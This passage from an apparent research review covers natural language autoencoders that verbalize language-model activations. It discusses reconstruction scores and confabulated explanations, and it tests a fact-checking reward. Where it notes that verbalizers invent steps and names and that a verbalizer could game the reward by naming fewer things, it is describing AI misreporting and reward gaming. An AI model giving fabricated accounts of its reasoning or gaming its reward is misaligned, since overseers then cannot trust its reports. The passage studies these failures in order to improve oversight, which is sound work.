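The group that steered Gemma on maths problems found negative values of this kind when they varied the price of a can of soup in one problem and tested released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. For all three, the average direction of the activations was a better guess than the reconstruction. For Qwen, this was true even across different problems. *VERS* (2026), which builds steering directions from edited explanations, reports an FVE of only 0.304 for its own small NLA on written reasoning.

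An explanation can be informative even when its reconstruction has a negative FVE. When the group corrected Qwen's reconstructions for a constant offset, more than three-quarters of them did better than predicting the average. The reconstructor had been making the same error on every maths problem, which hid some of the information in the explanations.

The group also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the problem statements and some example explanations, and asked it to make up explanations without access to the activations. A single made-up explanation usually led to a worse reconstruction than the verbalizer's, but the best of ten did about as well. As with picking the best of five pictures from a brain scan, picking the best of ten explanations can itself add information, here up to 3.3 bits. The result makes the reconstruction score weak evidence that an explanation reports hidden reasoning, though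 it doesn't show that reading the activation is useless.

The explanations also leave it unclear whether the steps they describe come from the latent vector or from the verbalizer. On the 123 easiest problems, when Gemma's answer was right, 76% of its explanations hinted at steps that could have led to that answer, compared with only 14% when it was wrong. Gemma may have followed no coherent steps when it failed. But a verbalizer that recovered the problem and the answer, then made up a method, would produce a similar pattern, because it is easier to invent steps towards a right answer than towards a wrong one.

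### Rewarding correct names

More reconstruction training does not reliably make explanations more useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether NLAs could reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint had misled a model, or catch a fabrication. Every score improved early in training, but extended training could lower some of them. They reduced the number of false claims by changing the method, and also let their NLAs use activations from several layers and positions. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) scores usefulness, confabulation and writing quality separately as reconstruction improves.

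The study with the name-swapping experiment also tested a direct remedy, which was to add a fact-checking term to the verbalizer's reward. The term is the share of names, numbers and similar items in an explanation that also occur in the source text. An explanation that mentions Jake and the number 17 scores 0.5 if only Jake occurs in the source. Over 800 further training steps, this share rose from 12.4% to 41.7%.

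Ten language models acting as judges chose explanations from the new training 83.6% of the time. In an earlier comparison, they chose explanations produced after ordinary reconstruction training over those produced before it only 54.5% of the time, which is close to an even split.

The remedy checks whether a name occurs but not whether the claim about it is true, so an explanation that reversed who sued whom could still get a full score. A verbalizer could also raise its score by naming fewer things. Because the reward compares explanations with the text, it can't check claims about what the model is doing with that text. The experiment covers one model, and nobody has yet published a replication.

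The FVE hardly changed, going from 0.413 before the change to 0.419 after it, while the share of names and numbers found in the source more than tripled. The earlier explanations had therefore supported almost equally good reconstructions even though most of their specifics were wrong. A text can carry information about an activation even when its literal claims are false.
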